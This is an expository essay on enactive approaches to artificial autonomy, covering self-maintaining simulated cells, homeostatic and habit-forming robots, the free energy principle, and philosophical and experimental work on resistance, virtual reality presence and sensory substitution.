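An example from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart shows why regulation alone is not enough. They imagined a robot that must keep moving around on a table without falling off, and they were willing to call it cognitive as long as it did so. Froese and Ziemke added an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. By the same definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. A constraint that an experimenter can add or remove at will matters only to the experimenter.

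Froese and Ziemke call generating an identity the "hard problem" of enactive AI. Engineers can't design the identity directly, because it would then come from them rather than from the system. Artificial evolution has the same problem, since a designer still specifies the basic form of the individuals it selects among. The remaining option is to design an environment in which an agent would form by itself.

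De Loor and colleagues set out these ideas as a list of five. An agent should generate its own identity or, as a compromise, at least be able to change it. It should also generate or change its sensorimotor identity, meaning the organisation of its sensorimotor loops, and regulate its structural coupling under a viability constraint. They added a principle of irreversibility, which requires the agent's actions to change its surroundings, in some respects permanently, so that after certain actions it would never again perceive them in the same way. They wanted only some changes to be permanent, because an agent could not form a stable relation with a world that changed whenever it acted.

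A beaver meets this requirement. It fells trees and dams a stream, then lives beside a pond, where different things are within reach. A bulldozer also changes the landscape permanently, but the new landscape doesn't change how the bulldozer works. So the principle is useful only if the changed surroundings then change the agent, as De Loor and colleagues intended.

These principles suggest three questions about any machine that supposedly maintains itself: whether it detects its own failure, whether the standard for failure comes from the machine itself, and whether it stops existing if it fails. Parisi's robot detects its "thirst", but the designer chose what counts as failure, and the robot would survive without water.

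### Cells that repair themselves

Researchers have come closest to generating an identity in simulations of simple cells. Bourgine and Stewart's mathematical model has four components. A diffuses in from outside, B is repair material, C forms the membrane, and D is waste. Three reactions connect them:

A + A → B (inside the cell, with the membrane as catalyst)

B → C (where B meets a hole in the membrane)

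C → D (as the membrane decays)

The membrane keeps B from escaping, and B repairs holes in the membrane. Suppose that 1 per cent of the intact membrane decays each minute and that B fills 9 per cent of the holes. The holes will settle at 10 per cent of the surface, because 1 per cent of 90 and 9 per cent of 10 are both 0.9. If the cell has less B and can fill only 4 per cent of the holes each minute, they will settle at 20 per cent. B can also escape through a large hole, which slows the repairs further, so a cell that has lost too much of its membrane may never recover.

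Froese and Ziemke accept this as a model of a system that generates its own identity, but the cell cannot do anything about a shortage of A. Repairs happen wherever B runs into a hole, and the cell cannot detect that its holes are increasing and change its behaviour in response. Froese and Ziemke compare it to *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that has little use for adaptive behaviour because it gets what it needs from surroundings that hardly vary.

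De Loor and colleagues point out that the model also fixes the position of the membrane in advance, so the cell can't bend or lose its shape. In 2007 two members of the Brest group, Manac'h and De Loor, simulated a cell that could do both. Springs held the pieces of its membrane together in a continuous three-dimensional space. The springs decayed over time, and substrate that entered the cell could restore them when it met a catalyst trapped inside. The repairs worked for a while, but particles kept colliding with the membrane and deformed the cell until it fell apart.

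The group reported this as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce the stability that simplified mathematics predicts. The collapse also shows roughly how precariousness works in a living cell. The programmers made the springs decay but did not write a rule that the cell should die. It died because its repairs could not keep up with the damage. The comparison holds only within the simulation, since the computer was unharmed and could run the same cell again.

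Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell that moves. They extended a two-dimensional model published by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe in 1974 with rules that let single pieces join the membrane, leave it or shift to a neighbouring square. In uniform surroundings the cell drifted at random. When one side of the grid had more substrate, the membrane broke and mended more often on the side facing away from the supply, and the cell moved towards it. Round cells followed the gradient faster than spiky ones.

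The cell's movement toward food wasn't programmed. It came from the same process that kept the membrane whole, so Froese and Ziemke treat the cell as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own. This is reasonable as far as the source of the movement goes, but the cell lacks adaptivity because it doesn't regulate its movement according to how well it is doing. They suggested adding adaptivity through the rate at which pieces leave the membrane, which affects the cell's shape and therefore its speed. If the cell's own condition could alter that rate, a cell in poor condition might become rounder and reach food sooner. In 2009 they knew of no artificial system that both produced itself and regulated itself in this way.

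### The robot with swapped sensors

Other researchers focused on adaptivity rather than self-production. Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, simulated a robot that could recover after its left and right light sensors were swapped. People eventually adapt to goggles that distort their vision, and evolution is very unlikely to have prepared them for that specific change, so Di Paolo looked for a more general mechanism.

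He took it from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. As Williams explains in a thesis on homeostatic systems, Ashby built an electromechanical device called the Homeostat to demonstrate ultrastability, in which a system stays stable by keeping certain essential variables within limits. When a variable leaves its limits, the system changes its own settings, and it goes on changing them until the variable returns. In Di Paolo's robot, the essential variables were the activities of the neurons in its network. The recovery went as follows:

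1. Artificial evolution selected robots that approached one light after another and also kept the activity of their neurons from becoming too high or too low.
2. Di Paolo swapped the sensors of the evolved robots, which made them move away from the light.
3. In most cases the unfamiliar pattern of stimulation pushed some neurons out of their normal range.
4. An evolved rule then altered the strength of the connections leading into those neurons.
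5. The connections kept changing until the neurons were back in range. In the robots that recovered, this happened once they were approaching lights again.

A simplified robot makes the change easier to follow. It turns left at a rate of

*turn* = *w* × (*left input* − *right input*)

where a negative result means turning right. With *w* = 1 and a light on its left, the inputs might be 0.8 and 0.2, so the robot turns left at 0.6, towards the light. After the swap the inputs are 0.2 and 0.8, and it turns away at the same rate. It can recover if *w* changes to −1. Nothing in the robot measures whether it is getting closer to the light, so *w* changes only because some neuron is out of range. The right value of *w* will stop the changes if evolution has produced a network that is in range only when the robot approaches lights.

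Evolution need not produce such a network. In the simplified robot, the neurons might also be in range at *w* = 0, and then the connections would stop changing and the robot would drive straight past every light. Froese and Ziemke argue that, in the whole approach, the link between stable neurons and successful behaviour is largely arbitrary because the limits on the neurons' activity come from outside. De Loor and colleagues compare these limits to the range in which an animal must keep its temperature or blood sugar. But an animal dies if its blood sugar falls too far, whereas a neuron that leaves its range only triggers a rule, and a robot that never recovered would keep driving in the dark until the trial ended.

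De Loor and colleagues had a different objection: the robot learned nothing lasting. They argued that if someone returned the sensors to their original positions, the network should in theory return to its original state, and one could repeat the experiment any number of times without changing the robot in any important way. They contrasted this with the saying that one never forgets.

They argued for this without testing it, and it isn't obviously true. Many different sets of connections might keep the neurons in range, so the network need not return to the one it started from. They also report that the longer the robot had worked in one arrangement, the longer it took to adapt to another, so its past did affect it. The criticism is stronger if it is about useful memory. Someone who had learned from several swaps would adapt to the next one faster, but the reported effect shows only that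 a long-established arrangement is harder to give up. An experiment could test this by swapping the sensors back and forth many times and measuring whether recovery speeds up.

Networks of this type can retain useful information. Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey evolved a simulated robot that had to find food at either the warm or the cold end of a temperature gradient. It learned which end to try, improved over successive trials, and changed its preference when the experimenters moved the food, although the strengths of its connections never changed. The neuron whose activity changed most slowly appeared to track which kind of environment the robot was in. This answers part of the complaint about memory, although artificial evolution had selected the robot for this task. The robot doesn't satisfy the irreversibility principle, because nothing it did changed its environment.

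Engineers also have practical reasons to want robots that adjust themselves. In *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, Baldini (2026) argues that robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled settings because they can't deal with unexpected situations. He investigates ways for robots to modify their behaviour while running, so that they work more effectively. For that purpose, it is an advantage that the people who use the robots set the standard by which they are judged.

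### Habits that sustain themselves

Di Paolo later suggested building robots that would acquire "a way of life", meaning habits that sustain themselves as a smoker's habit does. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* (Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, 2019) defines a habit as an adaptive, precarious and self-sustaining network of processes in the brain, the body and their interaction with the surroundings.

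Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran turned the idea into a working model in 2014. A simulated robot's sensor readings and motor settings at each moment correspond to a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, the point traces a path, and the program leaves markers along it that record the point's position and direction. When the point later comes close to these markers, they draw it towards the old path and push it along in the same direction. The markers fade unless the point passes them again.

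Suppose a marker loses one unit of strength a minute and gains ten each time the robot passes. A path the robot repeats every five minutes will grow stronger, while one it repeats every twenty minutes will disappear. Egbert and Barandiaran found that, under some conditions, the robot settled into patterns of behaviour that sustained themselves in this way. The patterns depended on the robot's body and surroundings as well as the markers, because the robot could return to a path only if its movements brought back the right sensations.

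The designers wrote the rules for reinforcement and fading, but they didn't specify which habits should form. The resulting standard is therefore closer to being the robot's own than the limits on Di Paolo's neurons were. The markers also correct small deviations by pulling the robot back towards the path. A habit ends if the robot stops repeating it, although the robot itself carries on and may form another.

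The same description comes uncomfortably close to fitting the trampled path that De Loor and colleagues mention. The path will vanish if people stop using it, but nobody thinks that taking another route wrongs the path. An enactivist can answer that a footpath isn't adaptive, because it does nothing to attract walkers when it begins to grow over. That is right, but the habits in the model don't clearly pass this test either. The pull towards a path in the model comes from that path's markers, so it weakens as the habit fades, just when an adaptive system would have to do more to maintain itself.

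Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese also ask how there could be bad habits if whatever sustains a habit is good by that habit's standard. They answer that a person's habits form an interdependent whole. In their view, a habit is bad when it seriously harms the person's well-being by overruling other habits that the situation calls for, even though expressing it is good for the habit itself. A drinker who misses her daughter's school play because she is at the pub has a bad habit in this sense.

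The definition works for people, but it depends on their having a well-being that their habits can harm. Suppose a robot in a model like Egbert and Barandiaran's develops only one habit, turning in circles in a corner. By that habit's standard, the robot is doing perfectly well. If it had a dozen habits, circling might crowd out the rest, but it is unclear why that would be bad for the robot unless it already needed the others for something. Habits can explain how an agent comes to care about more than survival, as the smoker does, but it is less certain that they could make an agent care about anything in the first place.

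### Sensorimotor autonomy and free energy

Kiverstein and colleagues want a general mathematics for the sensorimotor autonomy that such habits would give an agent. They propose the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to describe how living things keep their order. The principle starts from the observation that an organism spends most of its time in a small part of the states it could be in. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. The surprise of a sensory state *s* measures how improbable it is for that kind of system:

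*surprise* = −ln *p*(*s*)

If a fish has a 0.99 probability of sensing water and a 0.01 probability of sensing air, the surprise is about 0.01 when it senses water and about 4.6 when it senses air. The fish could be surprised in this sense without feeling surprised or noticing anything.

An organism can't calculate the surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can work with free energy instead:

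*free energy* = *surprise* + *error*

The error measures how far the causes implied by the system's internal states are from the causes that best explain *s*. It is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as the surprise, and keeping free energy low keeps the surprise low too. A system can lower its free energy by changing its internal states to fit the world, or by acting so that it senses what it expects. The second method is called active inference. A fish that wriggles back into the water after a wave leaves it on the sand reduces its free energy by acting.

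The mathematics of active inference applies to more than organisms. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam will gradually swing in step, and each can be described as inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, and they don't think the pendulums are agents. Adaptive active inference, as they call it, also requires a system to choose among sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects from each. To do this, the system has to weigh actions expected to bring about the states it prefers against actions expected to give it information.

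Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, which chose between running and tumbling. It tumbled when it expected to learn more by doing so, and ran when it expected the food concentration to rise. By balancing the two, it managed at least some chemotaxis. Kiverstein and colleagues regard the changes in its free energy as a signal of how well it was doing, and therefore as a simple form of adaptivity.

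They then sketch how to describe a self-sustaining network in the same terms. Each process has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, made up of the states through which it affects other things and they affect it. Process A enables process B if A's effects keep B in the states B needs to continue. Operational closure then requires every process to enable another and to be enabled by another.

Two groups of critics doubt that the mathematics can describe living agents. Di Paolo and colleagues object that a system that keeps returning to the same set of states retains no trace of its history, while organisms change permanently as they develop, learn skills or go through metamorphosis. This resembles De Loor's complaint about the robot with swapped sensors. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that, in simple linear systems, the principle's assumptions hold only if the system and its surroundings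 influence each other symmetrically. But an adaptive agent is supposed to control the interaction in a way that its surroundings do not.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply to the first objection that a system which balances exploring against exploiting what it knows will keep reorganising itself and never settle for long. They reply to the second that the mathematics is an idealisation, which a real system can violate for a time while conforming to it on average. Idealised models are normal in science, but this one will not help engineers build an agent's control over its interactions if it leaves that control out. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the formal models of sensorimotor autonomy have yet to be built.

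The simulated bacterium doesn't fill the gap. Its programmers gave it the ability to run and tumble, and it would keep both abilities however seldom it used them, so neither is a self-sustaining habit. The programmers also made it prefer rising concentrations. It registers whether it is doing well, but by their standard, and it would not starve if it did badly. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves say that the free energy principle needs the enactive approach to solve the problem of meaning. This seems right, because the principle's mathematics applies equally well to pendulums, which have no norms, though it could describe an agent's norms once the agent had some.

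### Who evaluates and who sets the standard

The most widely used learning methods are not designed to make systems maintain themselves. Rafiee and Sutton compare five methods by who evaluates the behaviour and who sets the standard.

| Method | How evaluation works | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Training compares each output with a label | The people who labelled the data |
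| Symbolic planning | The system checks whether stated conditions hold, usually yes or no | Goals that people specify in advance |
| Control | The system constantly measures its distance from a target | The designer's target or cost function |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent judges whole stretches of behaviour by their results, including delayed ones | The reward function |
| Intrinsic motivation | The agent generates its own rewards, often for getting better at predicting or controlling things | Less fixed in advance, but still not the agent's own organisation |

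Rafiee and Sutton group language models with supervised learning, arguing that they imitate human text and can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal. This underrates current models that work as agents, which can write tests for their own code and correct it when it fails. The tests do provide an external signal, but the model initiated them. The point about standards is stronger, since the model usually works to meet a user's request.

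None of the five methods makes the system's existence depend on the outcome. For example, a reinforcement learning agent that walks off a simulated cliff normally starts the next trial back at the top.

The term "intrinsic" can also be an overstatement. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) compares a reinforcement learning agent with an "enactive" one in a maze containing food. The reinforcement learning agent received 5 points for reaching food and lost 9 for hitting an obstacle. The enactive agent attached values to its interactions, not to places: 10 for a successful step, −1 for walking into a wall and −0.3 for a turn. It learned sequences of interactions that tended to work, and bumped into walls less often over time. When both agents could look only a very short way ahead, the enactive agent collected 50 to 60 units of food and the reinforcement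 learning agent about 20. The enactive agent's performance declined as it tried to use longer sequences.

Hadfi describes these values as intrinsic motivation, but they are fixed numbers that the designer chose, and none of them refers to food. The agent collected food because the values favored walking and the food was in its path. It would have walked just as much in an empty maze.

Reinforcement learning driven by internal needs ties the reward to the agent's condition. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a version in which the agent has a set point for each need, such as a certain level of energy. Its drive is its distance from the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive:

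*reward* = *drive before* − *drive after*

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal provides 30 units. An agent at 60 has a drive of 40, and the meal reduces it to 10, so the reward is 30. An agent at 90 ends up at 120, and its drive rises from 10 to 20, so the same meal has a reward of −10. The value of food now depends on the agent's state, as it does for an animal, and the agent can learn to look for food before it runs out.

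Froese and Ziemke's criticism of Parisi's robot applies here too if the energy level is only a number in a program. The designer could set it to 100 or to 3,000, or make the agent need to be near blue tiles. If the number is the charge in a real robot's battery, the designer can still choose a foolish set point, but the robot will stop when its charge reaches zero, whatever its reward function. The main difference from the robot confined to one side of a table is that a low charge is bad for this robot's continued operation regardless of anyone's rule. But like any machine that only has to recharge, the robot doesn't have a body that falls apart if it fails to do so.

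### Bodies that can be damaged

Chris Melhuish and colleagues built EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest unrefined biomass in onboard fuel cells. If it could gather enough food for them, it would depend on its own foraging for the energy to keep foraging. It is more precarious than a robot with a charger, because starved microbes die and someone would have to replace them. Froese and Ziemke nevertheless think that the microbes have something at stake, rather than the robot. The robot doesn't produce its own body, and they agree with its builders that EcoBot-II is a partnership between a robot and living things.

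They also point out that foraging and energy production would depend on each other, so the two together might form a self-sustaining unit even though the robot alone did not. The connection would be stronger if the microbes' condition and the robot's controller influenced each other. The suggestion fits the definition of autonomy, which concerns processes, not objects. But it leaves open what would have the perspective, since it would be odd to say that the foraging has a point of view but the robot doing it does not.

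In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies. Engineers usually protect robots with hard materials, but Man and Damasio suggested soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect a tear or harmful pressure and learn to keep its body in working order. In their view, feelings inform an organism about the state of its body. They hoped such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feelings and so begin to care about what it does.

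A robot built in this way would register real damage to its body. What counts as damage would depend partly on its materials, because a torn actuator works badly whether or not a designer has labelled tears as bad. Fragility alone achieves little, since a wine glass is also fragile. The proposal becomes interesting when the robot's behaviour determines whether its body lasts. Even then, the robot would only be protecting a body that people had built, while a cell constantly rebuilds its own.

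More recently, researchers have begun to address rebuilding. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues reported a process they called robot metabolism. Their robots are made of identical bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. The bars can assemble into larger structures, which can take in more bars from their surroundings or from other robots and shed broken ones. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill considerably faster.

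These robots can replace the material of their bodies, which neither EcoBot-II nor a torn soft robot can do by itself. But they can't make bars, and a robot that finds none stays as it is. To be precarious in the enactive sense, it would have to lose bars constantly and fall apart unless it kept finding more. Need-driven learning could then let it detect a shortage and look for replacements, without a designer having to decide that running out was bad for it. Engineers have little practical reason to build such a robot, because most customers want one whose parts last.

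## Resistance: how something is met as real and outside oneself

A robot that had to keep finding new bars could also fail, because a magnet might not hold or another robot might already have taken the last bar. Something resists an agent when it does not yield to the agent's action as the agent intended, in a way the agent can explore. De Loor and colleagues base two of their premises on resistance. One is that virtual reality lets its users construct meaning because it resists them, and the other is that a machine could negotiate its own resistance with a user's. They say little about what resistance is, but philosophers had connected it with reality long before virtual reality existed.

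### The world as what opposes the will

It is hard to explain how anyone could get the idea of outside things from receiving sensations alone. Maine de Biran, an early nineteenth-century French philosopher, started from effort instead. When a woman lifts her arm, she is aware of willing the movement and of her muscles resisting a little before they give way. He thought this was how she came to know both herself and her body. A wall resists too, but it doesn't give way however hard she pushes. She can therefore tell her own body from other things by whether the resistance gives way to her effort.

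Whether something moves as a person intends doesn't always show whether it is part of them. A leg that has gone to sleep doesn't respond, yet its owner rarely mistakes it for part of the outside world. A well-oiled door moves at a touch without becoming part of the person who pushes it.

In an 1890 essay on the origin of our belief in the external world, the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey argued that this belief grows out of the experience of an impulse that something holds back, rather than from inferring the world as the hidden cause of our sensations. The person must intend a movement and find, while still intending it, that it doesn't happen. Pressure on the skin is not enough, since a hand resting on a table feels pressure too.

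Martin Heidegger objected in *Being and Time* (1927) that only someone who is already trying to get somewhere can meet with an obstacle. Resistance therefore can't be what first gives her a world, because she needs one to have somewhere to go. Dilthey's account is still a good one of how people find out that a particular thing is real, but the objection is a problem for anyone who hopes that resistance will give a machine its first meanings. A wall would stop a machine that wasn't trying to do anything, just as it stops a rolling ball, but the machine wouldn't meet the wall as an obstacle.

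### What the Brest group means by virtual reality

Tisseau (2018), in *Enaction et réalité virtuelle*, reports the common view that the real is what exists, resists and persists, and that the virtual does not. On this view, "virtual reality" is an oxymoron, like "eloquent silence". For a constructivist, who thinks the mind builds reality, the phrase is closer to a pleonasm. Tisseau doesn't choose between these views, and defines virtual reality as a simulation of entities that interact in real time with one another and with users.

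Tisseau explains the definition with three pictures of Pinocchio. In the first, which stands for immersion, Geppetto watches the puppet. In the second, which stands for interaction, he works its strings to see how it reacts. In the third, which stands for autonomy, the strings are gone and the puppet moves by itself. Tisseau groups immersion and interaction under a principle of presence, which concerns the user, and makes autonomy a separate principle, which concerns the virtual entities. Autonomy was already in the title of his 2001 thesis, *Réalité virtuelle : autonomie in virtuo*. He argues that a simulation needs autonomy because things in ordinary life are independent of one another, and leaving this out would fail to reproduce a form of reality.

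Tisseau uses *in virtuo* to describe an experiment in which a person takes part in a running simulation. An engineer can calculate the angle at which an aircraft will stall, but a trainee in a flight simulator experiences the stall when she pulls back too far on the stick and the nose drops, though she wanted it to rise. Tisseau calls this living through a thought experiment.

The Brest group takes resistance of this kind to be the essence of virtual reality. According to the group's 2014 paper, most developers instead try to reproduce what the body perceives and does as accurately as the equipment allows. Users greet each new display with enthusiasm but soon find it still imperfect. De Loor and colleagues argue that realism matters less than developers think, since a skilful novel can make a reader feel more present than a boring film with the latest rendering. They want virtual characters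 that resist the user and evolve as she deals with them.

The example of the novel supports only half of this claim. Readers can feel present in a story without visual realism, but a novel doesn't resist their actions either, because they can't act on the story. Nor can resistance define virtual reality, since a spreadsheet that rejects a faulty formula also resists. The claim is more convincing as an account of what makes a virtual world worth acting in.

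The equipment itself should resist the user as little as possible. According to *Distic immersif*, a French conference paper on immersive technology, an effective device is one the user forgets. A headset cable that tugs at her neck resists her in Dilthey's sense and so makes the cable real to her.

A world can also resist too much. De Loor and colleagues look for a balance between enough resistance for an agent to retain its interactions and enough plasticity for it to keep evolving. Someone working with bare hands leaves no lasting mark on water and hardly any on granite, but she can shape clay, which keeps its shape while she decides what to do next.

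### Three kinds of resistance

The examples so far mix three kinds of resistance. A wall exerts a force on the body. A flight simulator may exert no force, but it constrains an action's effects in a lawful way. Another person can oppose an action because she wants something else.

| | Force against the body | Lawful constraint | Opposition by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brick wall | Yes | Yes | No |
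| A game's physics engine | Only through special equipment | Yes | No |
| A random number generator | No | No | No |
| A puppet | Yes, from its weight | Yes, from its joints and strings | Only from someone else who holds the strings |

Resistance does not require felt force. In a video game, the physics engine calculates how objects move and collide. A player who uses a keyboard to push a heavy crate up a ramp feels no weight, but the crate slides back, and it slides back less if she takes a run at it or finds a gentler ramp. She can learn a lot about the crate this way.

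The random number generator needs more explanation, because it frustrates people too. Suppose someone pushes a door equally often at the handle and near the hinges. It opens nine times in ten at the handle and one time in ten near the hinges. Overall it opens half the time, so anyone who doesn't know where she pushed is as uncertain about the result as about a coin toss. Information theory measures this uncertainty as 1 bit. For someone who does know, the remaining uncertainty is

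−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Where she pushes therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the door opens. Now suppose a random number generator decides instead, so that the door opens half the time wherever she pushes. It stays shut just as often as before, but where she pushes now carries no information. She can learn the odds by counting, but nothing she does will change them, so she has nothing to explore.

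Resistance can be entirely predictable, as when a brick wall stops everyone who walks into it. The erratic responses of the small neural network in the group's 2014 demonstration would count as resistance only if the user could discover how they depended on her actions.

The amount of information can't be all there is to resistance, because a light switch that always works carries a full bit and never resists. Resistance also requires failure, and failure depends on what the person wanted. For example, a door that sticks near the hinges is no obstacle to someone who wants it shut.

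A puppet shows how hard it is to recognise opposition from outside. If a child pulls a puppet's arm and it pulls back, the cause may be a spring or a puppeteer. The child could try pulling in a new direction. A spring will follow the same rule, whereas a puppeteer may change tactics to keep hold of the arm. But a chess program also changes its replies to block each new plan, and it is at least doubtful that losing would matter to it. Adjustment is good evidence that something is organised to oppose a person, but it doesn't establish that the thing has an aim of its own which the opposition serves.

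### Being there

Virtual reality researchers use "presence" for the experience of being in a simulated place. The psychologist Mel Slater recommended reserving "immersion" for features of the technology, such as a wide field of view, and "presence" for what the user experiences. This distinction lets researchers ask which features of the equipment produce the experience.

In 2009 Slater divided the experience of virtual reality into two illusions. The place illusion is the feeling of being in the virtual place, even though the user knows she isn't. It depends on the sensorimotor contingencies the system supports. If she crouches to look under a virtual table, the view has to change as it would in a real room. The plausibility illusion is the feeling that what seems to be happening is really happening. It depends on events that the user didn't cause but that relate to her, such as a virtual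 stranger who looks up when she comes near.

The place illusion gives little support to the Brest group's emphasis on resistance. It requires sensations to change lawfully with the user's movements, but nothing has to frustrate her. She may look under the table and see exactly what she hoped to see. Plausibility is closer to the group's idea because it requires some things in the world to be outside her control.

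In *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments*, Michael Meehan and colleagues (2002) had people in headsets walk to the edge of a virtual pit with a room several metres below. For some visits, the researchers put a low wooden ledge on the laboratory floor exactly where the virtual ledge appeared, so that people could feel its edge with their feet. Their heart rates rose more with the wooden ledge than without it.

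The ledge was only a few centimetres high, so the real drop was harmless, but it gave people's feet the support and the edge that their eyes led them to expect. The result is good evidence that touch can make a seen drop more convincing, but weaker evidence that force has a special role. The ledge also made touch and vision agree, and agreement between the senses might strengthen presence whether or not anything pushes back. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by comparing the ledge's effect with that of a sound that changed correctly as people neared the edge.

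People's hearts sped up even though they knew there was no pit. A person can therefore feel present in a place without believing she is there.

### Whether virtual things are real

Slater calls these experiences illusions, which suggests that the user meets nothing real. Rebuschi, in *Pour un (pseudo)dualisme du virtuel*, asks whether someone who fights a virtual monster is really seeing and acting. The philosopher Chalmers says yes in *Le virtuel et le réel*, the French translation of a 2017 paper. He defines virtual reality as an immersive, interactive, computer-generated environment, and argues that its objects exist, its events really take place, and perceiving it need not involve an illusion.

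Chalmers thinks that virtual objects, including avatars, are real digital objects, made of bits in a computer, which have real effects on one another and on users. Most philosophers who have written about virtual worlds instead take them to be fictional, giving a virtual monster the same status as Tolkien's Gandalf. Chalmers thinks that video games have misled them. When an actor plays Gandalf casting a spell, the spell is fictional, but the actor's body and gestures are real. Similarly, when a player's avatar takes the part of Gollum stealing the ring, the theft is fictional, but the avatar and its movements are real. The point is clearer in Second Life, a virtual world with no story or set goal. Someone who picks up a coin there uses a virtual body to take possession of a virtual coin, without pretending to have an ordinary one.

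The coin also does well on the common standard that Tisseau reports, because it exists as a digital object, stays where it is if someone tries to take it without permission, and is still there after its owner logs off. Chalmers thinks a virtual version of a thing is only sometimes a thing of that kind. For example, he thinks a virtual library is probably a library but a virtual kitten is not a kitten.

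His view that virtual objects are digital objects, not fictions, removes one objection to De Loor's project. If he is right, a person and a program can act on the same virtual door, and each can find that the other has shut it. If the door were a fiction, they could share it only as two readers share a character. However, being able to act on the same door as a person doesn't make the door matter to the program.

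### Finding something at a distance

Many things, such as a toothache, are real without seeming to be outside us. Sensory substitution lets researchers watch adults begin to perceive things as outside themselves through an unfamiliar sensory channel.

The best-known device is the Tactile Vision Substitution System, which Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues developed for blind people in the late 1960s. It converts a video camera's image into a pattern on a 20-by-20 grid of small stimulators, which press on the user's back or chest, or in later versions on the tongue. Lenay and Steiner write in *Beyond the internalism/externalism debate* that when the camera stood still on a table, users could distinguish very little and felt the stimulation on their skin. When they moved the camera themselves, they learned to recognise shapes, and after 10 to 15 hours of practice they perceived objects in front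 of them. They could still attend to the tickling on their skin, which sometimes irritated them, but it was distinct from the object.

A camera on a table also supplies less information than a moving one, so these results alone don't show that users must be in control. Lenay and Steiner add that users could not shift their attention away from the skin while an experimenter controlled the stimulation. This suggests that control matters, though it might work partly by holding attention, as with the kittens in the carousel.

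Charles Lenay and his colleagues reduced the device to a single light cell on a finger and a single vibrator. The vibrator was on when enough light reached the cell and off otherwise, so the user received one bit at any moment. A motionless user could learn only whether there was light in front of her finger. Yet after several minutes of moving the arm and hand, blindfolded people could point towards a lamp and say roughly how far away it was. Blind people did about equally well.

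They could do this because the movements that keep the finger pointing at the lamp depend on its distance. Suppose the lamp is straight ahead. The user swings her arm, of length *b*, to the right by an angle *θ*, and then turns her hand back to the left by an angle *γ* until the vibrator comes on. Measured from her shoulder, the distance to the lamp is

*L* = *b* cos *θ* + *b* sin *θ* / tan(*γ* − *θ*)

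which is the formula of Lenay and Steiner with the angles measured differently. With an arm of 60 centimetres swung out by 30 degrees, she has to turn her hand back by about 62 degrees for a lamp 1 metre away, 41 degrees for one at 2 metres and 35 degrees for one at 4 metres. For each distance, the same relation between the two angles holds wherever she puts her arm. It is a sensorimotor invariant, and a user who has mastered it has all she needs to work out the distance.

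### Lenay's objection

In *Perceiving at a distance*, Lenay (2021) came to think that this explanation fails because it accounts for the ability to determine a distance but not for the experience of something as over there, separate from oneself.

The first of his two reasons comes from experiments with people who didn't know what their device was for. In 1986 William Epstein and colleagues gave blindfolded participants a tactile substitution system without explaining it. The participants discovered and mastered the relation between their movements and the stimulation, but they did not take it to mean that they were perceiving an object at a distance. Malika Auvray and colleagues obtained similar results in 2005 with a device that turned images into sounds. Only one condition, in which people could interrupt the signal by moving a piece of cardboard in front of them, significantly helped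 them understand that the cause was at a distance.

Users in the earlier studies knew that there were objects in the room and that the device was for perceiving them, and this knowledge may have helped them perceive the objects. In 2010 Joshua Siegle and William Warren tested the single light cell again and found that people perceived the object's distance correctly only when they attended to the object instead of to their arm movements. In these studies, control of the sensor helped people find an invariant, but control and an invariant together were not enough for them to perceive the object's distance correctly.

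Lenay thinks the cardboard gave participants the answer, because it suggested that the signal had a separate cause. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of spontaneous discovery. But the cardboard may also have helped by giving participants a second way to act on the signal. Without it, a participant could change the signal only by moving the sensor, so she could not distinguish facts about the world from facts about the device. With it, she could also keep the sensor still and block whatever was reaching it, which made sense only if something lay beyond the cardboard.

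His other reason is mathematical. For a lamp at 2 metres, the values of *γ* and *θ* at which the vibrator comes on form a curve on a graph. Someone could explore the same curve with a computer mouse that set off the vibrator whenever the cursor crossed the line. The same pairs of numbers would produce the same signals, but she would be tracing a shape by touch instead of locating a lamp. She could not tell from the law which she was doing. Just as a structure of compensable changes can belong to a room or to a musical scale, this invariant fits something near as well as something far.

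The argument is sound for a user who can only move her arm and hand, but weaker if she can walk. If a lamp is 2 metres away, she can walk up to it and burn her fingers, and the angles at which the vibrator comes on will change predictably as she approaches. None of this follows from a curve on a page. Lenay could reply that the larger set of actions and sensations is only a more complicated shape in a space with more dimensions. That is true, but "a shape in the space of everything I can do" may then be just an unusual description of an object in a room.

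### Why other people might be needed

Lenay bases his own proposal on a difference between touch and sight. Nobody can touch another person without being touched in return, but a person can see someone who is looking the other way, or be seen without knowing it. He suggests that people first experience separation when they can no longer hold someone else's attention, and that distance in space gets its meaning from this experience. In his account, a thing's position is the place where contact with it would have to be mutual. From anywhere else, a response is possible but not certain. He compares the situation to hunting, in which each animal tries to see without being seen.

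Lenay argues that a perceiver first treats everything as something that might respond, as the psychologist Jean Piaget thought young children do, and only later learns that some things, such as a cup on a table, cannot look back and respond only to contact. In his account, a perceiver first becomes aware of a space outside itself by encountering other perceivers, and then perceives lifeless objects as located in that space.

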